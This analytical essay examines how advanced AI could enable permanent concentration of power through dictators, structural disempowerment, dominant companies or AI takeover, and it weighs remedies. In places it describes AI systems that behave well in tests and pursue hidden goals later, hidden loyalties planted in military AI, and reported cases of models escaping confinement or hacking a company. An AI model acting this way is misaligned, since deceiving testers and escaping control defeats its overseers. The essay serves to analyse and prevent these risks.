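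| Foreign defeat | Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years | Nothing, unless the ruler also overpowers other countries |
| Economic failure | Soviet party members lost faith when they saw how much richer other countries were | AI could do the work, and a world government would have no richer neighbours |

It is unclear how much difference an undying ruler would make. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2023) reports that Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But it also cites an analysis by Anders Sandberg indicating that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

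These findings are compatible, because most dictators lose power in some other way before they grow old. Let *d* be the yearly chance that a ruler dies of old age and *r* the yearly chance of losing power for any other reason. If both stay constant, the average length of rule is roughly

T = 1 / (d + r).

With invented values of 2% for *d* and 6% for *r*, a ruler lasts 12.5 years on average, or about 17 without ageing. If *r* is only 0.5%, ending ageing extends the average from 40 years to 200. Immortality therefore adds most to the rule of someone who has already dealt with rivals, generals and crowds, as Stalin and Mao largely had. Even 200 years is far from permanent, and a regime would have to keep its total risk below about 0.07% a year to have an even chance of lasting a thousand years.

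### A regime designed to last

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible to build institutions that pursue almost any chosen goal for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They say little about whether anyone would build one. Their argument assumes that the institution starts with military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to create it.

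Such an institution first has to preserve its goals. A stored mind could answer questions about situations its creators never imagined, whereas nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology. Computers can protect the stored data by keeping several copies and going with the majority wherever they differ. If each of five copies has a 1% chance of a particular error, and the errors are independent, the majority is wrong about once in 100,000 cases. The copies would have to be kept far apart, because a meteor that hit a building holding all five would destroy them all.

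The institution then has to keep following those goals as the world changes. It could reset its AI systems to saved states, and have less experienced copies question more experienced ones to look for reasoning that the originals would reject. An institution very averse to change could forbid philosophical inquiry altogether, or halt technological progress to prevent hard new questions from coming up. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman are less confident about this part than about storing information or suppressing rivals, because nobody yet knows how to give an AI system exactly the goals its makers intend. They point out that this problem would be easier for a dominant regime, which would need only human-level AI and could use slow and expensive safety methods because no competitor could overtake it.

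A ruler does not need all of this at the start. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", in which a government secures its position for ten years, uses those years to secure the next twenty, and uses those to secure the next forty.

Whether this leads to permanent rule depends on how quickly the risk of losing power falls. Suppose the risk is 10% in the first ten years, and each later period is twice as long as the one before. If the risk stays at 10% per period, the regime has about a 35% chance of surviving ten periods, or 10,230 years, and it will certainly fall eventually. If the risk halves each period, the chance that the regime never falls is about 81%. Permanent rule therefore requires a risk that keeps shrinking forever, which no government has ever managed, though the risk never has to reach zero.

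MacAskill also expects that future rulers could choose their subjects' preferences, because most new minds would be AIs and their makers would design them. Making subjects love their ruler would remove the threat of revolt, which surveillance can only suppress, so the ruler would not need secret police. However, the people alive at the start would still have their own opinions.

### What could still bring it down

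Foreign rivals are the most obvious remaining threat. Even an immortal ruler with a perfectly loyal army could lose a war. But MacAskill thinks future technology could make territory much easier to defend than to conquer, in which case several rival regimes could last indefinitely side by side.

In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review on Overcoming Bias, Robin Hanson argues that immortality guarantees neither a takeover nor stable values. Firms, cities and nations can outlive their members by centuries, yet their values often change greatly. Software doesn't age either, but it "consistently rots" as the systems around it change. He thinks lasting control would require one power to get far ahead of everyone else very suddenly, which he doubts will happen.

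His examples show that long-lived institutions usually change, but few of them had the means or the wish to prevent it. A company that could consult an exact copy of its founder's mind every day might change less. Hanson's doubts about a sudden lead do more damage to the case for permanence, because Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman assume dominance rather than argue for it.

A ruler's copies might not be loyal. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading himself in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies, but each copy of a selfish person might want to rule. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman expect purpose-built AI to be easier to control. But if that control failed, they think AI systems would probably end up ruling the world, so this would not necessarily free anyone else.

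Poor information has also damaged autocracies. Stalin ignored overwhelming evidence that Hitler was about to invade, and Hitler ensured his own defeat by declaring war on the United States. Caplan, in Bostrom and Cirkovic's book, blames such mistakes partly on the influence of one person's quirks and partly on fear, because anyone who warns of a disaster sounds disloyal. An AI adviser would have no family to fear for, but a ruler who dislikes bad news could have it trained to withhold such news, and might then make the same mistakes. They would be less likely to bring down the regime if no foreign enemy were left to exploit them.

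Finally, a dictator might change their mind and give up power, or keep it and become gentler. MacAskill thinks dictators are less likely to reflect seriously, because they never have to answer an opponent's arguments. He also worries that people will one day be able to edit their own beliefs, which would let a zealot make themselves unable to doubt. But Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that almost nobody might want to build an institution they could never alter themselves. A ruler could therefore hold power permanently and still change how they use it.

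The argument that such rule would last is strongest if the ruler already controls the whole world with reliable AI, and much weaker if the ruler controls a single country. Some remedies are therefore risky because they would centralize power globally. Hanson warns that a central body strong enough to prevent competition between values could itself impose one set of values on everyone. Caplan has the same worry about turning to world government to prevent global catastrophes.

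### Cruelty that serves a purpose, and cruelty that doesn't

Caplan argues that totalitarian regimes needed only a small fraction of their brutality to stay in power. They used most of it to try to turn ordinary people with selfish concerns into willing servants of the state. People don't want to change so much, so the regimes threatened them, and made the threats believable by carrying them out on a massive scale.

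A ruler with AGI would have less reason to do this, since AI could supply the willing servants, but would also have less reason to keep people healthy, educated or alive. How people were treated would depend much more on the ruler's character than it did under rulers who needed taxes and soldiers.

Althaus and Baumann are especially worried about sadists. They argue that advanced technology might let a sadistic ruler create suffering on an unprecedented scale, and that under permanent global rule nobody would be left to restrain the ruler. They call this an s-risk, or suffering risk, which is a risk of astronomical amounts of suffering. In the past, both torturers and their victims eventually died. If software minds can suffer, uploading might remove both limits, and a ruler could also copy the victims.

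Althaus and Baumann acknowledge that any specific scenario like this is speculative. The cruelty is not hard to imagine, given how Hitler and Mao enjoyed their enemies' pain, but it is much less certain that someone like them would want suffering on a scale far beyond what they could watch. A sadist who wants to see a few enemies suffer would be horrible for those people but would not cause an astronomical catastrophe. That requires a ruler who wants huge numbers of strangers to suffer, or who believes they deserve eternal punishment.

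### Does secure power improve people?

*How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* is a debate between two writers on the forum LessWrong about what an ordinary powerful person would do with a superintelligent AI that obeyed every order. The writer cousin_it expects terrible outcomes, while Seth Herd is guardedly optimistic.

cousin_it argues that rulers treat people worse the more power they have over them. King Leopold II was good to the Belgians and horrible to the Congolese at the same time, so his character alone can't explain the difference. Leopold exploited the Congolese for profit, which a ruler with AI would not need to do. But the early United States did not need Native Americans either, and it treated them terribly. A ruler rich enough to be generous might still prefer newly designed creatures to humans, or might force a religion or ideology on everyone.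 If several such rulers competed, cousin_it expects those who spent least on ordinary people to win.

Herd replies that history is a poor guide because no past ruler was ever truly safe. A king who lost his throne might see his family tortured, and rulers who live with such threats become suspicious and brutal. Herd thinks competition for power corrupts people and secure power probably "purifies" them. Someone with nothing to fear and an honest AI to answer any question would be well placed to become a better person over decades or centuries.

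Herd's argument requires only that the ruler care slightly more about people's welfare than about making them suffer, because such a ruler would give up almost nothing by telling the AI to make everyone's life better. Giving away 1% of an enormous and growing economy could make people richer than they have ever been. cousin_it doubts that rulers would have so much to spare, because competing rulers can spend any amount of wealth on fighting each other. That is a good objection when there are several rulers, but it has little force against a single ruler with no rivals.

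A commenter on the debate questions whether comfort improves people. The commenter argues that people often change because something in their life is going wrong, and that an AI that can supply endless entertainment would remove that pressure. The commenter also doubts that a three-year-old who got everything they asked for and never faced a challenge would grow into a good adult. Herd answered that the ruler's values don't have to improve, because the average person's values would already produce good results. The argument then depends less on moral growth and more on who the ruler is.

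The experiments in which power made leaders greedier are some evidence against Herd's view, but those leaders held only a little power for a short time, and no experiment can test the effects of a century of absolute security. Both writers are also extrapolating from people in quite different circumstances, and Herd says everyone should feel unsure about this.

Herd's optimism is more plausible for some dark traits than for others. A Machiavellian ruler who manipulates people to get ahead would have little left to gain from it. A narcissist would still want admiration. Herd suggests that the easiest way to win it is to make people's lives better, but concedes that the ruler could instead have the AI make everyone adore them. Someone with no empathy might not bother to be generous, however easy it was. A sadist hurts people for pleasure, so being secure in power would give them no reason to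 stop.

Herd accepts this last exception. He guesses that fewer than 1% of people are sadistic towards most beings, but that malevolent people are overrepresented in positions of power. He estimates a 1% to 10% chance that a person among those most likely to gain control of AGI would be truly horrible, and that the outcome would be too. The upper figure implies that such people are at least ten times as common among likely controllers as in the population. Landay and colleagues found a weak link between psychopathy and leadership, which would only about double the share of such people, though the finding concerns ordinary managers, and psychopathy is not the same as sadism.

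Herd argues that letting one person rule the world may be less dangerous than giving everyone AI that can invent new weapons, though he does not recommend it. cousin_it thinks widely shared AI would let people defend themselves. Both would prefer that nobody build such AI, or that its makers give it good values of its own instead of making it obey someone.

### Would a human ruler be worse than an AI?

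Davidson (2025), in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, leans towards thinking that a takeover by a person using AI would be worse than a takeover by AI itself. He calls the essay a rough research note and is not very confident in its conclusions.

Davidson expects a typical AI to live up to human moral standards better than a typical human does, because the two are shaped by different incentives and oversight. Evolution often rewarded humans for being selfish or cruel, and ordinary life still sometimes does. Developers try to reward AI systems only for being helpful, honest and harmless, and can monitor them far more closely than society monitors a person.

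Neither a typical human nor a typical AI would seize the world. If an AI did, its training must have gone badly wrong. Davidson thinks the main failure might be that it never learned to accept human control, in which case its other values could still be fairly good. A person who took over would probably be self-obsessed and have dark traits, and might be sadistic or want revenge, which he considers unlikely in an AI. The January 2025 version of his essay described people willing to take over as "likely dark triad". By May he had softened this to say they are more likely to have such traits.

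Davidson also gives reasons against his own view. Dark-triad people often behave badly to get ahead, and a person who already rules the world has less need to do so. Future AI systems may learn mostly from automated tasks that reward them for finishing the job, with kindness only a small part of their training. An AI like that might fill the future with things that have no value to anyone.

In the LessWrong discussion of Davidson's essay, the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger replied that Davidson is right if AI is easy to align and wrong if it is hard to align. The difficulty affects both whether AI takes over and how bad its values would be if it did. Another commenter argued that an AI takeover is much more likely than a human one to cause human extinction, because almost no competent person wants humanity to die out. Life might someday improve even under a dreadful human ruler, but humanity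 could not recover from extinction.

Another commenter questioned whether a human ruler would spare humanity. The commenter argued that Hitler was limited by his need for other people's cooperation, and that he might have killed more than 95% of the population if he could have replaced anyone on Earth with something he liked better. Other commenters disagreed about what would happen to the rest of the universe. A cruel ruler may have little interest in distant galaxies, so life there could be good, but a ruler who wants to live as long as possible might claim those galaxies' energy too.

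Much of this disagreement is about which outcomes to compare. An AI that doesn't care about humans might leave the world empty. A decent human ruler would probably do better than that, but a sadist could do worse, so the comparison depends on how likely each kind of ruler is.

Suppose extinction has a value of 0 and the best possible future a value of 100. Let *m* be the share of malicious people among those who would seize power, *g* the value of the future under any other human ruler, and *h* its value under a malicious one. The expected value of a human takeover is then

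V = (1 − m) × g + m × h.

All the numbers below are illustrative. They set *g* at 50 and try two values for *h*.

| Share of malicious seizers | V if *h* is −100 | V if *h* is −1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 48.5 | 39.5 |
| 10% | 35 | −55 |
| 50% | −25 | −475 |

If *h* is −100, human takeover is worse than extinction only when *m*, the share of seizers who are malicious, is more than a third. If *h* is −1,000, the threshold falls below 5%, which is within Herd's range of 1% to 10%. The thresholds are lower if the alternative is an AI with fairly good values. If the future under that AI were worth 20, human takeover would be worse than AI takeover once *m* passed 20% with *h* at −100, or about 3% with *h* at −1,000.

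Malicious people could make up a much larger share of those who seize power than of those who have the chance. The less willing other people are to seize power, the larger that share becomes. In the earlier risk calculation, 10% of controllers were callous, and 80% of those would choose to dominate. If 20% of the other controllers would do the same, callous people make up about 31% of those who take over. If only 1% of the others would, the figure is about 90%.

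Herd thinks good people might also seize power if their AI convinced them that the alternative was a permanent dystopia or everyone's death. Callous people would then be a smaller share of those who take over, so the average outcome of a takeover would improve. But a callous ruler would be no less likely, because in both versions of the calculation 8% of controllers are callous people who choose to dominate, and the takeovers by others are additional.

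## Comparison with structural, institutional and AI-takeover accounts

In most of the scenarios so far, somebody decides to seize power. But most people could also lose their say in the world's future because an AI decided to seize power, or without anyone deciding to.

### When rulers no longer need workers

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could lose control of their societies without a coup or any sudden jump in what AI can do. It argues that companies and governments serve people partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or shopping elsewhere, but mostly because these institutions can't function without human work. In the United States, pay for labour has made up about 60% of GDP for over a century, and consumer spending, which comes mostly from people's earnings, is around 70%. A government that wants tax revenue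 and a good army has a selfish reason to keep its people healthy and educated.

AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would remove that reason. A company that insisted on human approval for every decision would lose business to one that let AI decide. Employers would stop training people for jobs that AI was about to take, which would make AI the better choice even sooner. Governments would automate their offices and armies for fear of falling behind other countries. Each decision makes sense to the person making it, and nobody has to want power. Most people might get richer at first while their influence shrank, though AI-run businesses might later outbid them for land and energy.

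Kulveit and colleagues object that taxing AI companies to pay everyone an income would move the problem to the state. Governments have had to listen to taxpayers because they need tax revenue, but a government funded by AI taxes would no longer need its citizens' money, and its citizens would depend on it for their income.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) points out that the rulers of rentier states already gain little by educating the population, because these states get most of their income from oil or other resources. Countries rich in resources tend to have slower growth and more poverty than others, a pattern known as the resource curse. Drago and Laine expect AI to have a stronger effect, because oil companies still need some workers and oil eventually runs out. They suggest watching where states get their revenue. In 2022, taxes on companies provided 11.5% of revenue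 in the average OECD country (members are mostly rich democracies). Oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia, and Drago and Laine would worry if governments came to depend on AI companies for a similar share of their revenue.

Norway escaped the resource curse. Its oil fund is worth over $300,000 per person, and its people are among the best off in the world. But Norway was already a stable democracy with honest officials and a free press when it found oil. If the same is true of AI, countries need good institutions before automation, since they may not be able to build them afterwards.

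Oman and Equatorial Guinea are better evidence on how much a ruler's character matters, though two countries are too few to settle the question. Each had the same autocrat for decades, and each earned slightly over $8,000 per person from natural resources between 1995 and 2014. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Eibl and Hertog, the political scientists whose comparison Drago and Laine quote, argue that rulers' policies reflect the threats they see to their own survival, not that Sultan Qaboos was a better man than President Obiang. If they are right, AI that protected a ruler from every threat would make generosity rarer, whoever ruled. If the difference was character, such AI would make the ruler's character matter even more.

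Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, doubts that people would accept their own decline as quietly as *Gradual Disempowerment* suggests. All the feedback loops in that paper make things worse, as though a society could slide into catastrophe without serious conflict or organised opposition.

American politics in 2026 gives this objection some support. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats won at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats in November, and that AI was perhaps the fourth or fifth biggest reason for the backlash against the government. He also reports that 67% of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly, and 2% too slowly. But President Trump opposes binding AI rules, and overriding his veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. These voters also still have jobs and pay taxes, while Kulveit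 and colleagues worry about a time when they don't. Resistance now therefore has to produce rules that last until then.

### Rising to the top within the rules

A company or government could also concentrate power lawfully. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-enabled coups*, describes how in *Extreme power concentration*, an 80,000 Hours profile last updated in December 2025. Large projects have always needed many people: the Manhattan Project employed 130,000 at its peak, and Amazon employs 1.5 million. With AI workers, a small group could do as much, and would earn much of the money that now goes to employees. The world spends roughly $50 trillion a year on human labour. A company that collected a tenth of that would have more than seven times Walmart's revenue.

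A small lead could also grow. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) points out that this happens whenever the growth rate keeps rising, even if every company follows the same path. Suppose two companies are six months apart. If each one's AI workforce doubles every year, the leader's is always about 1.4 times as large as the other's. If instead the first doubling takes 12 months and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the leader's workforce is 1.4 times as large after 12 months, twice as large after 18, and nearly five times as large after 22.5. Nothing could grow like this for long, because the workforce would be infinite after two years, but a few such doublings might be enough for the leader.

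Even so, it would be hard to outgrow the rest of the world by economic means alone. Hadshar notes that a country or company would have to start with more than half the world's output, give up profitable trade and stop its technology from spreading. No country now has more than a quarter of it, and no company has even 1%.

Hadshar's main example is a fictional company, Apex AI, whose AI learns to do AI research in 2029. The US government puts all American AI development under a council because it fears China. Apex gets three of the nine seats and supplies the council's security, data analysis and AI advisers. By 2032, AI companies pay most federal taxes. The president proposes blocking a merger that would give Apex control of 60% of the country's AI computing power, but the council's economic models predict a collapse and the proposal is dropped. By 2035, Apex's executives and their partners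 could openly seize control, but they don't need to because their systems draft most of the proposals and assess the options.

In a March 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, Hadshar described a version with less intrigue. Elections continue, but political parties choose candidates with the help of AI from large technology companies, and the AI favours candidates who approve of those companies. Nobody has a job, so the candidate who offers the best handouts wins. Voters are getting richer and have little reason to complain.

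Something similar already happens in autocracies. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) reports that some scholars emphasise how authoritarian rulers undermine courts and elections, while others argue that rulers use such institutions to strengthen themselves. If the second group is right, the fact that a parliament still meets is weak evidence that it still decides anything.

Hadshar concedes that power may stay widely spread. AI might not speed up its own development enough to give anyone a large lead, and today's powerful people would resist newcomers. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, and that anyone who predicts a catastrophe from it should explain how the power becomes harmful and why attempts to correct it fail.

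Hadshar's main answer is that people may not understand what is happening until it is too late. Events may move too fast, and the AI advisers people consult may favour the companies that built them. The profile describes this as the least-studied part of the problem. The experiment by Velez and colleagues also counts somewhat against Hadshar's answer, because eight weeks of covert persuasion barely changed people's opinions. But a biased adviser could still influence decisions by leaving out an option, without changing anyone's political views.

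### When no human is in charge

In an AI takeover, AI systems use the same abilities to pursue goals that their developers accidentally trained into them. The systems behave well during tests, gain access to companies, computers and weapons, and act on those goals once people can no longer stop them. Until then, their owner may appear to be preparing to take over the world, and may actually be doing so. Davidson said on the AXRP podcast that a president might give an AI control of a robot army because the AI seemed loyal, carry out a successful coup, and then lose power to the AI.

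There is already some evidence of AI systems getting out of control. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that AI agents from OpenAI hacked another technology company, Hugging Face, in the summer of 2026. In The Tribune's *It doesn't go nearly far enough* (2026), Senator Chris Van Hollen says OpenAI has reported several cases of models breaking out of confinement during tests. These incidents are very different from an AI ruling a country, but they show AI systems acting in ways their developers did not want.

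AI could also end up in charge without trying to seize power, if managers and ministers delegated one decision after another to it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies this kind of gradual loss of control as unintentional. Such a loss belongs with the structural account, even though it could leave people just as powerless as a takeover would.

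### The four accounts side by side

| | Malicious actor | Structural | Institutional | AI takeover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is ill intent necessary? | Yes | No | No | Not in any human |
| How many people act? | One or a few | Millions, for their own reasons | The leaders of a company or government | None at the decisive moment |
| Speed | Days for a coup, years for a lawful route | Years or decades | Years | Possibly sudden, after long obedience |
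| Warning signs | AI loyal to one person, leaders who avoid audits | Workers' share of income falls, states live on AI taxes | One developer pulls ahead, officials depend on its AI | Models deceive testers or escape |
| Best evidence | Past dictators, AI that obeys orders people refuse | Oil states | Lobbying by rich companies, elected leaders who became autocrats | Escapes from tests |
| Weakest premise | Callous people are much likelier to gain control | People won't resist in time | One developer's lead will last | An AI able to take over would want to |
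| Main remedy | Limits on every office, screening | Influence for people that doesn't depend on their work | Competition, shared access, outside oversight | Better alignment and testing, slower development |

### One company, four outcomes

Suppose a company like Apex has AI a year ahead of everyone else's and sells it to most businesses and much of the government. Asking what would have prevented a bad outcome helps tell the four accounts apart.

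A callous chief executive might have their company's AI build secret loyalty to them into the systems the company sells to the army, then use that loyalty a few years later. This probably wouldn't happen under a different chief executive, or if an auditor found the hidden loyalty in time.

Suppose the chief executive never breaks a law and sincerely believes the company is protecting the country from China. The company accepts each new contract because the government would otherwise have to use worse AI. Ten years later, ministers can't govern without the company's AI. Replacing the chief executive would change little, because the company would still hold the same contracts. A legislature could still break up the company, but only if it could work out how to do so without relying on the company's AI.

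But breaking it up into ten equal competitors would not solve the structural problem. Their customers would still replace workers with AI, the government would still depend on AI taxes, and voters would still have nothing the government needed. Competition might even speed this up by making AI cheaper.

Finally, the executives might intend to give their power back, but their AI might have been waiting for a chance to pursue its own goals. A kind chief executive would not help in this case, and neither would ten competitors if they had all trained their AI in the same flawed way.

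Hadshar's own scenario is a mixture. The executives gain most of their power lawfully, but the AI they supply also quietly favours their company, and growing unemployment helps them without anyone planning it.

### Villains and incentives

Critics of the malicious-actor argument think looking for villains distracts people from ordinary incentives. Carvalho (2025), of the University of Oxford, complains that fears of "malicious superintelligence and killer robots" have overshadowed AI's political and economic risks, including the risk that AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. The complaint is about malicious machines, but it also applies to malicious people, because someone looking for psychopaths would not notice a well-meaning executive who gains power by accepting one contract after another.

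Defenders can reply that incentives explain how a person gains unchecked power but not what they do with it. Character should matter most where checks are absent, which fits Jones and Olken's finding that a change of leader has the largest effects in autocracies with few constraints. The 80,000 Hours profile gives weight to both views, warning that people willing to seize power are likely to have other bad traits and that secure power would tempt well-meaning people to abandon everyone else's interests.

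The two sides are mostly answering different questions, since structures decide who gets the chance and character decides what they do with it. The earlier risk formula can include both. Let D be the chance that whoever gains unchecked control chooses to dominate, which is the part of the formula in square brackets. Let *s* be the chance that people lose their influence anyway if that person doesn't. Once someone has unchecked control, the chance of a bad outcome is

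D + (1 − D) × *s*.

In the first invented example, D was 26%, and perfect screening reduced it to 20%.

| | *s* = 30% | *s* = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| No remedy | 48% | 30% |
| Perfect screening | 44% | 24% |
| *s* cut in half | 37% | 28% |

Screening is the better remedy only if people are unlikely to lose their influence by drift, and nobody knows how likely that is. The formula also treats all bad outcomes as equally bad, which is unfair to the defenders, because people who are comfortable but powerless are much better off than a sadist's subjects.

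The dangers can also add to each other. Automation reduces the number of helpers a would-be dictator needs, and the prospect of greater power may attract more ruthless people. Hadshar warns that competition for such power could lead people who are already powerful to take bigger risks. A callous leader might then automate the government faster to get rid of officials who object.

The number of people who share power also matters. In the Cognitive Revolution interview transcript *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson argues that ten rulers would be better than one because their moral views would be more varied and they would need to compromise. He also expects selection for psychopaths to be slightly weaker with ten. If 10% of candidates are callous and rulers are drawn independently, a single ruler has a 10% chance of being callous, while the chance of a callous majority among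 ten is only about 0.015%. But there is a 65% chance that at least one of the ten is callous, and that person might try to get rid of the others, as Stalin did. Ten rulers are therefore safer than one only if something prevents any one of them from taking over.

### What the probability estimates are worth

In the same interview, which the Future of Life Institute published on 17 July 2025, Davidson guessed that the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States in the next 30 years was "10% or something". Ignoring AI, he would have said around 2% based on existing political trends. He thought it was very hard to put a number on the next five years, but did not rule out a coup in that time.

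Most of the difference arises because he expects AI to improve quickly while the US government does little to regulate AI companies and other institutions do little to restrain the president. These are reasonable grounds for concern, but they don't determine a number. Nobody has staged a coup with AI, so we can't calculate a rate from past cases, and the 2% is also a guess.

Davidson's 10% estimate also covers coups by people who aren't malicious. In the earlier invented examples, callous people made up between 31% and 90% of those who took over. Multiplying these shares by 10% gives a 3% to 9% chance of an AI-enabled coup by a callous person, but this range is no more reliable than the guesses it's based on. It also doesn't measure how likely such a person would be to gain control of the whole world or keep power forever.

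In August 2025, Davidson told AXRP that AI-enabled coups were perhaps the second most important risk from AI, after AI takeover, but that extra work on coups would do more good because so few people were working on them. He also ranked coups above biological attacks by terrorists using AI, since many people want more power and very few want to kill everyone. The argument about motives is useful, though he said he had not studied the comparison in depth.

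The 80,000 Hours profile gives no probability for extreme power concentration, saying only that it is likely enough to be very concerning but far from certain. It does cite forecasts for some conditions that could lead to it. In a 2023 survey, researchers who had published at leading AI venues gave a 50% chance that by 2047 "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and a 50% chance that labour would be fully automated by 2116.

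It's hard to see why machines that do every task better and more cheaply would need another 69 years to take every job. The gap suggests that the answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey came before the rapid progress of 2026, and neither question covered who would control the machines. The profile also reports that forecasters on Metaculus, a prediction website, gave a 30% chance that a G20 country would field a fully autonomous lethal weapon by 2030. Such weapons would make a coup easier, but we could not infer from them whether anyone would attempt one.

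### Limits on positions

Rules that limit an office apply whether its holder is cruel, well-meaning or mistaken. Separation of powers is one such rule. A president, a legislature and a court can restrain one another only if they can act separately, which would be difficult if all three relied on one company's AI for advice. Each would need its own AI supplier, or at least its own experts to check the advice.

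Contracts can also divide power. In the Cognitive Revolution transcript, Davidson suggests that AI companies could insist on monitoring the systems they sell to governments, on the grounds that they can't otherwise guarantee the AI is safe. The same monitoring would reveal illegal orders. However, the Pentagon's response to Anthropic's conditions suggests that a government may refuse such terms.

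80,000 Hours recommends training AI to follow the law. Davidson thinks this could eventually make democracies more stable than they are today. If AI systems throughout the economy, government and army refused to help anyone undermine democratic institutions, a coup would be about as hard as in a country where every citizen was firmly committed to democracy. People could still vote to change the rules. But AI that obeys the law would not stop anyone from gathering power lawfully. Kulveit and colleagues also worry that AI might help write laws too complicated for people to understand, in which case AI that obeys the law would protect people much less.

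Wider access to the best AI would help guard against both a would-be dictator and a dominant company. Besides the forms of sharing that *AI-enabled coups* proposes, Hadshar suggests building data centres in democracies outside the United States. But people with excellent AI could still have little influence if neither their employers nor their government needed them.

In the July 2025 interview, Davidson said that he knew of no outside organisation working to certify that AI systems have no hidden loyalties, and that evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research were not doing so. According to The Tribune, Amodei announced in September 2026 that Anthropic would open its systems to third-party evaluators. Representative Ted Lieu called this a good step, but said it would have limited effect if Anthropic could not control its models.

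Evaluators inside a company can notice things that its leaders would leave out of a report. With enough access, they could also look for hidden loyalties. But a company that lets evaluators in voluntarily can choose them and limit what they examine. An executive planning a coup could presumably send them away or hide the important work from them, although either would look suspicious.

Amodei wants the law to require such access. According to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026), the legislation he outlined on 30 November would also make companies assess the risks before training or internally using advanced models. Independent testers would examine the models, and the government could block unsafe ones. Companies would have to meet safety thresholds before developing their models further, and might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to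 build its successor. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Anthropic already makes itself wait 14 days, except for safety work, and has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks.

These proposals are mainly meant to keep AI under control, but the waiting period could also make power less concentrated. In the example of two companies six months apart, the leader pulled far ahead because each doubling took less time than the last. If both companies had to wait between generations, they might still be six months apart, but the leader would complete fewer doublings in that time. Its lead in capability would be smaller, and rivals and governments would have more time to respond.

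In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz calls even Anthropic's own standards "woefully inadequate" and says that by racing to build superintelligence, Anthropic encourages others to race too. Representative Ro Khanna wants AI companies to face civil and criminal liability, which could extend to executives personally. Legal protection for whistleblowers may be easier to pass, and Wiblin sees signs that it could win very large majorities in Congress. But it would do little in a company that had already replaced most of its staff with AI.

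### When the remedy concentrates power

An official who can stop a dangerous company may also be able to stop a political opponent's company. According to Freedom Bunker, Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video startup, says the regulator would be the weak point in Amodei's plan. He complains that Amodei discusses aligning AI at length but never mentions aligning the officials who would control it. He also thinks rules for the largest laboratories would help those laboratories keep newcomers out. Le Pogam has a commercial interest in light regulation, but his argument doesn't depend on that interest.

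Bills already before Congress raise the same problem. WLRN reports that the Frontier Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in case of an "imminent catastrophic risk". The commerce secretary works for the president, so a president who wanted exclusive access could press for restrictions on every company except a friendly one. Hadshar similarly argues that more government oversight of AI companies could make it harder for executives to seize power but easier for officials.

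Putting AI development under one government project would be riskier still. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) warns that a country that won the race to superintelligence might be vulnerable to a "snap coup", because whoever controlled the system could overthrow the government that had paid for it. An engineer or hacker might do this by inserting a backdoor.

A ban on superintelligence would avoid the need to choose who controls it. One criticism of the 80,000 Hours profile is that it omitted this option. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have announced a bill that would permanently prohibit companies from developing superintelligence. Amodei argues that stopping AI development is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. An effective worldwide ban would also require inspectors with access to data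 centres in every major country, and someone would have to control those inspectors.

In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues look for measures that don't create a regulatory system somebody could easily misuse, for example by concentrating power in a few companies. They recommend giving the government and the public more information about how companies use AI to do AI research. Sharing this information widely makes it harder for anyone to monopolise, but it only helps if somebody still has the power to act on it. Kulveit and colleagues admit that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for preserving human influence once the economy no longer needs people.

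The power to stop an AI system is also less dangerous than the power to give it orders, because a system that is switched off can't be used to run a country. The power to stop systems becomes dangerous when an official can switch off every AI system except one. A law could reduce this risk by making every suspension expire unless a court renewed it, and by applying the same standard to all companies and to the government's own projects.
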